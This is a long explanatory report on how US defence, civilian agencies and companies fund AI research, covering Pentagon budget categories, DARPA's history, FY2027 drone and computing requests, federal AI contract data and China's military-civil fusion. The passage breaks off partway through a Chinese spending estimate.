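# Military and Civilian Funding of AI Research and Its Effect on Competition

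## What is military AI research, and who has paid for AI research over time?

Military AI research is research on artificial intelligence (AI) that a defence ministry or an armed service pays for. AI is the part of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. In the United States, the armed forces were the main funder of AI research from the early 1960s to the 1990s. Companies have since become the main funders. Funders have some influence over which problems researchers study and who may use the results, so this change affects how AI develops and how states compete over it.

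The definition is based on who pays for the research rather than on its purpose because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, calls AI the quintessential example of such a technology. A program that picks out vehicles in satellite photographs, for instance, is as useful to a traffic planner as to a targeting officer. One can usually tell from the budget, but not from the program itself, whether the research behind it was military.

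### Three sources of money

Military AI funding is what a defence ministry or armed service spends on AI. This can mean paying a university for research, buying a finished product, or running one it already owns, so each use of the term needs to specify which kind of spending is meant. Civilian public funding is government money for AI research from bodies outside defence. In the US, these include the National Institutes of Health, the space agency NASA, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university science in general.

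Private AI spending is harder to state as one number because the ways of measuring it overlap. Analysts measure what companies spend on research, what investors put into AI firms, and what companies spend on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. For example, an investor might put $1 billion into a start-up, which spends $600 million of it on research, mostly by renting computers. The computers' owner might then use the rent to build another data centre. Adding the three measures together would count much of the same money two or three times.

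### From basic research to use

Governments budget separately for the stages between an idea and a working system. In basic research, scientists try to understand a subject without a product in mind, while in applied research they look for ways to meet a known need. Development turns the results into prototypes and then finished systems. Governments then buy the systems and pay for the operators, repairs and computing needed to use them.

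The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has the most detailed public version of this scheme. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* describes as a secondary designation. The Pentagon divides its budget for "research, development, test, and evaluation" into eight budget activities, which *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) explains for members of Congress and their staff.

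| Code | Name | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamentals, with no specific product in mind but some relation to long-term national security |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work on whether a solution to a recognised military need is feasible |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Trials of prototype systems in realistic operating conditions |
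| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering to meet fixed requirements before full production |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, upkeep of laboratories, studies |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Selected software projects, from development through purchase to operation |

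A mathematician who studies why image-recognition programs fail on unfamiliar pictures could use 6.1 money. An engineer who tests whether such programs can find trucks from a drone's altitude would use 6.2 money, and a team that flies a prototype over a training ground would use 6.3. Once the drone is in service, 6.7 money pays for improvements to its software. Purchase and use are normally funded from accounts outside this budget. Software fits this sequence badly because programmers keep revising it after delivery, so the Pentagon added 6.8 in its fiscal year 2021 request to try out a single account for software development, purchase and use.

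Little of the Pentagon's research and development money goes to what a university scientist would call research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that basic and applied research together took less than 10 percent of it in 2022, and that basic research received about a third as much as applied. By Sargent's count, including advanced technology development (category 6.3) raises the share to 15.8 percent of $119.3 billion. The largest share, 36.4 percent, went to upgrades of existing systems (category 6.7).

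For comparison, basic and applied research made up a third of all US research and development (R&D) in 2023, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF's statistical arm. National statistics no longer count 6.7 as R&D, so the comparison makes the Pentagon's research share look a little too low. But even with 6.7 taken out of the Pentagon's total, that share stays below 16 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts classified research under 6.7, so some of what looks like upgrading may be research, which would make the true share higher.

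Although universities receive only a small share of the Pentagon's very large budget, that money made up 46 percent of federal funding for university R&D in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Widder and colleagues think basic (6.1) research is less free of military purpose than its definition suggests. They collected 7,187 Pentagon calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023 and read a selection closely. One call, for a faculty fellowship, offered money for "blue sky" research and listed integrating "warfighters and future AI agents" among the possible benefits. Another, for basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", included a path to applied funding. They conclude that the "basic" label lets academics avoid thinking about what their work is for.

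The examples are real and come from several programmes, so the official boundary is clearly less strict than it looks. It is less certain how typical they are, because the paper interprets selected documents and does not count how often such language occurs. A call for proposals also describes what an agency hopes to fund, which may differ from what the winners do.

### Requested, enacted, obligated, potential

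Published figures for military AI funding can differ by a factor of ten or more and still all be correct, because they come from different points in the budget process.

Suppose the Army wants software to predict when helicopter parts will fail. The Pentagon asks Congress for $50 million (the request), and Congress budgets $40 million (the enacted amount). The Army then signs a one-year contract with a company, with options to renew for four more years and to extend the software to other aircraft. If the Army took up every option, it would pay $200 million. This is the potential contract value, and it is the number most likely to appear in the company's press release. At signing, however, the Army legally commits only $10 million, for the first year (the obligated funds). If the software disappoints, the Army can let the options lapse and not pay the other $190 million.

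The obligated $10 million is the best of the four figures for judging what the Army has actually paid for. A request, such as the $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing that Widder and colleagues cite for 2024, is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. The potential value is mainly useful for judging how big the deal could become.

### The military decades

AI research began with private funding. In 1955 four researchers, two of them from Bell Laboratories and IBM, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and the companies paid their own employees. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, credits the two firms with giving the young academics credibility they might otherwise have lacked. IBM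 soon became less interested, and around 1960 an internal report by its staff advised against broad support for AI.

By then the armed forces were paying for much of the work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program, with colleagues at RAND, a think tank the Air Force had set up, and ran it on a computer the Air Force had paid for. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine from a military-funded electronics laboratory. The Navy funded the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting links between simulated nerve cells), as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications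 of the ACM.

These projects were modest. Larger-scale funding began in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for information processing. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, considered AI a key to improving military command and control systems. One ARPA-backed project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The agency's money turned MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University into the leading centres of the field. According to the National Research Council, the agency provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

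Other research also relied on military funding. Haigh notes that military agencies supplied roughly 80 percent of all federal R&D money in the 1950s, and few other sponsors could afford computers. The NSF made few grants for computing research then.

Historians disagree about how much military funding steered AI research. Paul Edwards has argued that ARPA drew AI into a Cold War project of enclosing the country behind high technology. Haigh instead sees the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War budget to their own obsessions. Licklider's stated reasons for funding the research support Edwards. But ARPA gave money to groups it knew, without formal competition and without asking for particular results, which supports Haigh. According to the National Research Council, researchers such as McCarthy and Minsky could treat their work as almost untouched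 by immediate applications for the first ten to fifteen years. Their daily work seems not to have closely reflected ARPA's motives for funding it.

That freedom shrank after 1969. ARPA gave AI a formal programme and began to demand interim reports and tangible results. In the same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to a 1973 law.) Congress was concerned, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university science. Some basic computing research moved to the NSF as a result. But ARPA's managers now had to justify each remaining AI project by its value to the armed forces, a perverse effect for a law prompted by concern about military influence.

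There is little evidence that the United States went through a first "AI winter", a loss of funding and confidence that many accounts date from 1974 to 1980. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) puts its start even earlier, in the late 1960s. But the National Research Council found that ARPA's payments to its three main universities did not fall much, although the agency did withdraw money from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. By Haigh's count, the main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, but such growth is hard to reconcile with a severe lack of support.

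### Strategic Computing and the commercial market

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency chose three showcase projects: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60 percent of the money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defence firms.

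Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council breaks these sums down by agency, and from its tables one can work out that the Pentagon paid about 84 percent of the total in both years. The steady total hides a change underneath. In basic AI research the Pentagon's share fell from 73 to 59 percent, because civilian agencies nearly tripled their spending, from $12 million to $35 million. In applied AI research, where most of the new money went, the Pentagon's share rose from 92 to 95 percent. (The 84 percent is a share of federal money only and leaves out what companies spent on AI.)

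The initiative also attracted private investors, but many of their ventures failed. New companies sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the programming language of AI research, and collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations matched their performance. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones for the three showpiece projects. Confidence in AI and funding for it fell sharply in the late 1980s, and historians agree that this was an AI winter.

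Speech recognition moved between military and commercial funding for longer, and with more success. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, moved to Carnegie Mellon to work on the problem and built a system that relied on statistics about which words follow which. After a dispute over how to test the results, ARPA ended the programme and did not fund a successor. The Bakers went to IBM, then to a subsidiary of Exxon, and in 1982 founded their own company, Dragon Systems. DARPA gave Dragon the first of a series of contracts in 1986, a disk-drive maker later bought a quarter of its shares, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program for ordinary personal computers. Over 26 years, military research grants, corporate salaries, military contracts and private investment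 had all supported this work, so it cannot be classed as simply military or civilian.

Companies were taking a larger role in AI research well before the recent boom. The number of AI-related patents that the US government granted each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Private firms held the vast majority, and IBM held the most. Looser rules on patenting algorithms account for some of that growth. DARPA's budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

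Funding changed decisively after 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The Navy had once supported work on neural networks, and most of the field had given up on them by 1970, but they now had obvious uses in search, advertising and phones. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for between $400 million and $600 million, according to Work, and Facebook, Twitter, Intel and others also bought AI firms. Adjusted for inflation, Google paid about as much for one laboratory as the whole US government had spent on AI research in 1988. By the time the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, it was turning to companies for methods they had developed with their own money.

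### Who pays for American research as a whole

The shift in AI funding is part of a change across all of American science. *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, traces that change from 1957 to 2023. The federal government paid for nearly two-thirds of US R&D in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and still paid for about two-thirds in 1964. Jerry Coughter notes that business spent more than the government for the first time in 1980, by about $1 billion. Each paid for a little under half that year. By 2023, business paid for roughly three-quarters and the federal government for less than a fifth.

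Federal spending grew over this period, but business spending grew much faster. In constant 2017 dollars, federal spending rose from $42 billion in 1957 to $78 billion in 1964, stood at $76 billion in 1980 and reached $142 billion in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Business spending grew about sevenfold between 1980 and 2023. In basic research, the government was still slightly ahead of business in 2021, with 40 percent of funding compared with 36 percent, though the federal share had fallen from an average of 70 percent in the 1960s, SSTI reports.

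Defence's share of federal R&D funding fell from 84.6 percent in 1957 to 55 percent in 1964, rose to 62.6 percent by 1990 and stood at 50.5 percent in 2001, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*. War on the Rocks puts it at roughly 49 percent for 2023. The Pentagon funded 84 percent of federal AI research in 1988, as noted above, which was well above defence's share of federal R&D overall at the time.

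War on the Rocks attributes the decline to the growth of civilian research, mainly in medicine, rather than to a Pentagon withdrawal. Early figures in the center's table, *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*, support the general point. Between 1957 and 1963, federal R&D money for defence more than doubled, from $3.3 billion to $7.8 billion, while money for everything else rose almost eightfold. But medicine is a doubtful explanation for those years, because most of the decline came by 1964, when the federal government was building up its space programme.

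Some of the later decline in the Pentagon's share of federal R&D reflects a change in accounting. In fiscal year 2017, the White House budget office stopped counting upgrades in budget category 6.7 as R&D. Sargent puts the Pentagon's share for 2022 at 41.1 percent under the newer rules and nearly half under the older ones.

Multiplying the two shares gives defence's share of all American R&D funding, which fell from more than half in 1957 to about 9 percent in 2023. Its share of federal R&D funding, however, has begun to rise again. That share was 53 percent in fiscal year 2024, and the president's proposal for 2026 would have raised it to about 61 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*. The share would have risen even though defence R&D funding would have fallen from $105.7 billion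 to $93.4 billion, because the proposal would have cut civilian research by far more.

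## How much do the US military, civilian agencies and companies spend on AI?

American companies spend far more on AI than the US government does, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as military AI. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that investors put about $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research in 2024, less than a hundredth of that investment. For 2027 it requested about $113 billion for drones, AI computing and command systems, which is well over a third of the 2025 investment. Congress has so far approved almost none of the 2027 request.

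US fiscal years (FY) start in October of the previous calendar year, so FY2027 began in October 2026.

| Spending | Amount | Year | What the money pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI research | $1.8 billion | FY2024 | Research, development and testing | Request |
| Pentagon autonomy | $13.4 billion | FY2026 | Mostly development and purchase of uncrewed vehicles | Request |
| Pentagon autonomous warfare | $54.6 billion | FY2027 | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training, some software | Request; $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed |
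| Pentagon AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | FY2027 | Mostly computing infrastructure | Request; at least $46 billion depends on the same bill |
| AI contracts, all federal agencies | $7.2 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 | Mostly technical and information services | Obligated; potential value $91.8 billion |
| AI research outside defence | $3.3 billion | FY2025 | Research | Official total |
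| Private investment in US AI companies | $286 billion | 2025 | Whatever the companies choose | Invested |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About $360 billion | 2025 | Data centres, other buildings and equipment | Spent |

Adding up the rows would give a meaningless total, because they overlap and some are requests while others are money already spent.

### What the Pentagon requested

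The $13.4 billion request for 2026 was for autonomy, meaning machines that can do at least part of a task without a person controlling each step. It was more than seven times the AI research request of two years earlier, but the Pentagon was counting different things. The autonomy figure includes an autonomous boat's hull and engine as well as the software that steers it. It also combines programmes from several parts of the budget. The president signed full-year defence appropriations for 2026 that February, but the law has no single line to compare with the $13.4 billion.

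The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion in total for 2027, 44 percent more than Congress had enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Most of the AI money in the request was in two items.

One was $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, an initiative to buy large numbers of cheap drones and build up the industry that makes them. (The Congressional Research Service lists the same sum under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office in charge of such weapons, along with $1 billion in the regular budget.) The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money five ways:

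- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land and at sea
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for a supply network, including leased sites and thousands of containers
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let drones work together
- $4.3 billion to train operators and commanders and to run exercises

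Of the $53.6 billion total, only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, about 8 percent, is clearly AI spending. The drones and interceptors will contain AI too, but the public documents do not give its cost separately. The total also includes equipment such as shipping containers, so it overstates spending on AI.

The other item was $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This includes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 drone-footage project, and a network for sharing targeting data between the armed services. Most of the money, $46 billion, was for computing. Pentagon offices have been buying their own clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and the department considers this wasteful. It wants a shared network that the government would mostly own, with regional computing centres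 in the US and abroad and portable units in containers for use in the field.

This is AI spending by almost any definition, though most of it would buy equipment rather than research. The amount is somewhat uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found $29.5 billion for the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" in the Pentagon's purchasing and research accounts, $16.5 billion less than the Pentagon's own total. That count excludes operating costs and classified programmes, which may explain the difference.

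Both large requests would pay for several years of work, so comparing them with a company's spending in one year overstates the Pentagon's relative spending. Even so, $46 billion is about half of what Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.

### What Congress has approved

Congress normally funds the Pentagon through yearly appropriations bills. These need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to move forward, so the majority party usually needs some votes from the other party. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution, which sets the amounts but provides no money.

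The administration asked for $350 billion of the Pentagon's 2027 budget through reconciliation. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026), this money was mainly for the defence industry and new technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure. This part of the request included all of the $46 billion for AI computing and all but $1 billion of the money for autonomous warfare.

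The White House wanted to use reconciliation to raise defence spending without agreeing to matching increases for civilian programmes. The Pentagon's acting budget chief, Jules Hurst, gave the department's own reasons at a briefing in April. Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) reports that the department chose reconciliation to fund one-time increases and fast-changing technology such as autonomous weapons, and to have more freedom over when to commit the money.

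The Pentagon had also counted on reconciliation the year before, for $113 billion of its $961 billion request for 2026, according to CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026). Congress then passed the reconciliation law in July 2025, which gave national defence about $152 billion by the Congressional Research Service's count.

Congress has not yet approved the defence money requested through reconciliation for 2027. It passed another reconciliation law in June 2026, but that law provided $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security and nothing for defence. In July the House passed a budget resolution with room for $60 billion in defence money, about a sixth of the request, and the Senate put off voting on its own version. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International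 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that some senators thought $60 billion was too little for defence, others objected to spending without offsetting cuts, and others worried about the November elections.

After the elections, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion was "not gonna happen" (The Hill, *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’*, 2026).

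The regular defence bills do not fill the gap. The House Appropriations Committee's version has $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the amount the Pentagon requested in the regular budget, and the Congressional Research Service lists nothing in it for the AI Arsenal. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular funding in a November draft, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If the original $1 billion also survives, the group would get about $4 billion, or 7 percent of the total the Pentagon wanted.

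Neither bill had become law by late November. On September 1, Congress passed a stopgap that funds the government until December 11. According to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026), it holds Pentagon funding close to the 2026 level. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or increase production unless Congress makes an exception. Congress made some exceptions in this one, but a stopgap does not renew money that came through reconciliation.

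The Pentagon may still find money for drones, possibly by taking it from other weapons. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, raised that possibility in June when he asked how many "exquisite weapons and systems" the department would give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The White House also asked Congress that month for emergency funding, mostly for the war with Iran, including almost $12 billion for a group of projects that included drones and advanced computing. Democrats opposed the request, and Republicans have tried to fit most of it into a reconciliation bill instead.

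The Pentagon can be slow to commit money that Congress has approved. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, it had obligated only half of the funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee has a reason to point this out, since its members want defence funded through their own bills. But a slow pace is to be expected when a law gives large sums for broad purposes without the usual tables that assign money to each programme.

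### How AI spending can rise while research falls

Research and purchases come from different accounts, so a budget can increase one and cut the other. Suppose a defence ministry spends $3 billion on AI research and $10 billion on AI products. If it cuts research to $2 billion and doubles its purchases, its total AI spending rises 69 percent, from $13 billion to $22 billion, even though some universities could lose their grants.

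In its 2027 request, the Army asked for a larger overall budget and more money for drones. But its funding for science and technology, which covers the early stages of research, would fall by more than a quarter, from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion. MeriTalk interprets the cut as a retreat from early-stage research.

For the Pentagon as a whole, science and technology would get more money than in 2022, at least before inflation, but a smaller share of the research budget. MeriTalk puts the total request for science and technology at $25.7 billion. The Pentagon normally uses that term for categories 6.1 to 6.3, which came to about $19 billion in 2022. The whole request for research, development, testing and evaluation has grown much faster, to $343.7 billion. Science and technology would make up 7.5 percent of it, about half of its 15.8 percent share in 2022.

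Much of the remainder is not research in the ordinary sense. The Department of War overview puts $24.3 billion for critical minerals, such as rare earth metals, in category 6.7, which covers upgrades to existing systems. Another $16.3 billion in the same category would support suppliers of products such as missile parts, batteries and chemicals. Together these come to nearly $41 billion, more than one and a half times the whole science and technology request. Because a good part of the increase in the research budget is for mining, the Pentagon's planned expansion of science is smaller than the total suggests.

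### What federal contracts show

For the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a database of federal contracts for descriptions that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value.

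The $91.8 billion in potential contract value is a poor guide to spending. Much of it comes from contracts in which an agency agrees on general terms and then places and prices each order separately. So far agencies have committed about 8 cents for every potential dollar, down from 74 cents in the first search, which covered contracts up to January 2022, and 15 cents in the second, which ran up to September 2023. Agencies have therefore been signing contracts with much higher ceilings relative to what they commit, which alone makes potential value grow faster than spending.

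Some of the study's growth rates also do not match its dollar figures. The years in the table below are those of the three searches.

| Measure | Change in dollars | Growth as published | Growth recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated, all agencies, 2022 to 2024 | $261 million to $675 million | Over 150% | 159% |
| Obligated, all agencies, 2024 to 2026 | $675 million to $7.2 billion | 966% | 967% |
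| Potential, all agencies, 2022 to 2024 | $355 million to $4.6 billion | Almost 1,200% | 1,196% |
| Potential, all agencies, 2024 to 2026 | $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion | 1,912% | 1,896% |
| Potential, Pentagon, 2022 to 2024 | $269 million to $4.3 billion | 1,568% | 1,499% |
| Potential, Pentagon, 2024 to 2026 | $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion | 1,605% | 2,009% |
| Potential, Health and Human Services, 2024 to 2026 | $27 million to $138 million | 448% | 411% |

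Rounding explains the small differences in the first four rows but not those in the last three. The largest error makes the Pentagon's recent growth look slower than it was. The contract counts are also inconsistent. The study gives the Pentagon 657 contracts in 2024, but the second search found only 489 for all agencies. The 657 probably includes contracts from the first search as well.

A bigger problem for the growth rates is that the three searches cover periods of different lengths (about 63, 20 and 30 months). Agencies obligated an average of about $4 million a month in the first period, $34 million in the second and $240 million in the third. The monthly average therefore rose about sevenfold from the second period to the third, while the raw total rose almost elevenfold.

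A keyword search misses classified work and contracts whose descriptions don't mention AI, such as one for a missile with AI in its guidance system. It also counts the full value of a contract in which AI is a small part. Nobody outside the government can say whether the amount missed is larger than the amount overcounted. The $7.2 billion is best read as the value of contracts that agencies openly describe as involving AI, or about $2.9 billion a year.

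### Civilian agencies

The contract study understates civilian agencies' spending on AI because it leaves out grants to universities, which fund much of these agencies' research. It found only $138 million in potential contract value for Health and Human Services and $45 million for NASA.

The Pentagon's share is much smaller when measured by research funding. The official total for federal AI research outside defence was about $3.3 billion in 2025, nearly twice the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI research in 2024. These figures would put the Pentagon's share of federal AI research at about 35 percent, compared with 84 percent in 1988. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the Pentagon does some AI research in secret or as part of larger weapons programmes, but correcting for this seems unlikely to raise the share to anywhere near 98.9 percent.

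Both shares can be right because they measure different activities. The Pentagon dominates federal AI contracts, while civilian agencies fund most of the AI research that the government publicly reports. The research figures are more useful for judging military influence over what scientists study, and the contract figures are more useful to a company looking for government customers.

### Companies and investors

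The AI Index figure of $286 billion covers investment in private American AI companies in 2025. It does not include what large companies spend from their own profits, the source of most data-centre funding. For 2025, Amazon reported about $130 billion in capital spending, Alphabet $91 billion and Meta $72 billion. Microsoft spent about $65 billion in its financial year to June 2025, not counting equipment it leases. Together, the four companies spent roughly $360 billion.

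This total is too high as a measure of AI spending because it includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but it also leaves out spending by every other company. Neither figure measures research spending. A company might use a data centre to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and companies do not usually publish how they divide the costs.

### How large is the gap?

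The narrowest sensible measure of military AI funding is the $1.8 billion research request for 2024. Private investment, at $286 billion, is about 160 times as large. The broadest measure adds the 2027 request for autonomous warfare to the one for AI and joint command systems, for a total of $113 billion. Private investment is about 2.5 times that total.

If the four companies' capital spending is used instead of private investment, the ratios become 1 to 200 and 1 to 3.2. Changing the private measure therefore shifts the ratio by about a quarter, compared with more than sixtyfold for the military measure. Disagreements over whether the military is a minor or a major funder of AI are thus mostly about whether to count drones and budget requests.

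Both measures have serious faults. The narrow one compares government research spending with private investment that pays for much more than research. The broad one includes spending on containers and interceptors, counts several years of funding as one year's, and depends on Congress approving a request it has largely ignored. Without the reconciliation money, the broad measure falls to at most $13.5 billion, or about $1 for every $21 of private investment.

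The contracts are a more solid basis because they record commitments. Federal AI contracts total $2.9 billion a year across all agencies, about one-hundredth of private investment. This total leaves out military AI that contract descriptions do not mention, so the true gap is probably smaller. A reasonable estimate is that private spending on AI is 20 to 100 times military spending. The ratio would change a great deal if Congress funded the AI Arsenal.

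### Private money aimed at military buyers

Companies spend some of their own money on AI in the hope of selling to the Pentagon. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When it announced OpenAI's contract in June, it obligated about $2 million, or 1 percent of the maximum. Even if all four companies received the maximum, the total of $800 million would be less than Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment every four days, on average, that year.

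These companies already had large commercial businesses, so the contracts did not pay for their models. The money could also stop at short notice. Denford and colleagues recount that after Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk.

Venture capital firms pay for the early development of start-ups that sell mainly to armed forces, often years before any large order. These firms buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable. In June 2025 the American weapons maker Anduril raised $2.5 billion in a single round. All European start-ups in defence, security and related fields raised about $5.2 billion in 2024, according to the data firm Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund. Such totals depend on how many dual-use companies they include,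 since a firm that makes satellites or cybersecurity software may have few military customers. They also overlap with the AI Index total, because an investment in a drone company that relies on AI can appear in both.

The Pentagon is trying to attract more of this money by lending and investing as well as buying. Its Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that make things the military needs. The 2027 request includes $20 billion for the office, to support up to $200 billion in loans that Congress authorised in 2025. The request can be much smaller than the loans because it only has to cover their expected cost to the government, such as losses from unpaid loans. The Pentagon also asked for $1 billion to start a fund that would invest in technologies including AI hardware. Both requests also depend on reconciliation.

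That is a problem for investors as well as the Pentagon. A factory for drones or missile parts takes years to pay for itself, so its owners need to know that orders will continue. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues that one-time money does not give companies the steady signals they need before investing in research and production. The committee is again defending its own role, but the 2027 budget supports its argument. In the spring of 2026, a company might have built a factory to meet $53.6 billion of expected drone spending. By November, the most generous bill in Congress provided about $4 billion for the autonomous warfare group.

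## How does the balance differ in China, Europe and other states?

Companies probably also spend more on AI than the armed forces do in China and most of Europe, but there is much less evidence for this than in the US. China publishes no total for military AI funding, and the most widely quoted estimate comes from contracts awarded in 2020. Some apparently private AI funding in China comes from the state. The European Union spends far more of its common research budget on civilian than on military work. Ukraine's wartime government has concentrated on weapons.

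### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese state policy to make civilian technology serve the armed forces and to tie the defence industry more closely to the rest of the economy. An earlier policy, begun under Deng Xiaoping in 1978, worked mainly in the other direction by encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the fusion strategy in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence policy, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou recount in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Officials now use the phrase less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

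The state pursues the policy partly through procurement. It has lowered some barriers that kept civilian firms from bidding for contracts with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Most publicly advertised AI contracts are small, but a firm that wins one may later be invited to compete for larger contracts that are not made public. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies.

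The state also invests through government guidance funds, which ministries and local governments set up, often with money from state-owned companies and banks, to buy shares in industries they want to grow. Government funds invested roughly $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a Stanford University estimate cited in ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). That averages less than $8 billion a year. Companies can use the money for whatever their business needs, and the funds may later sell their shares at a profit, so this investment is neither military funding nor research spending.

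These arrangements make it hard to sort Chinese spending into military, civilian public and private categories. For example, a company that makes image-recognition software might raise money from a city's guidance fund and from private investors, then sell the software to both a hospital and the navy. Only the navy's payment would clearly be military AI funding, but the city may have invested partly because it hoped for such a sale.

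The PLA buys AI from a wide range of suppliers. McFaul and colleagues looked at 338 organisations that each won at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The researchers relied on what companies disclose about their owners, and expect many of the apparently independent firms to have hidden links to the state. They also do not credit the fusion policy with the range of suppliers, because they could not tell what caused it.

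### Estimating what the Chinese military spends

The usual figure for Chinese military AI spending is "more than $1.6 billion" a year. It comes from Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated it as follows:

1. They collected 18,354 public equipment contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had awarded between April and November 2020.
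2. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned". This produced 523 matches, of which they discarded 180 as irrelevant. The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of all the contracts.
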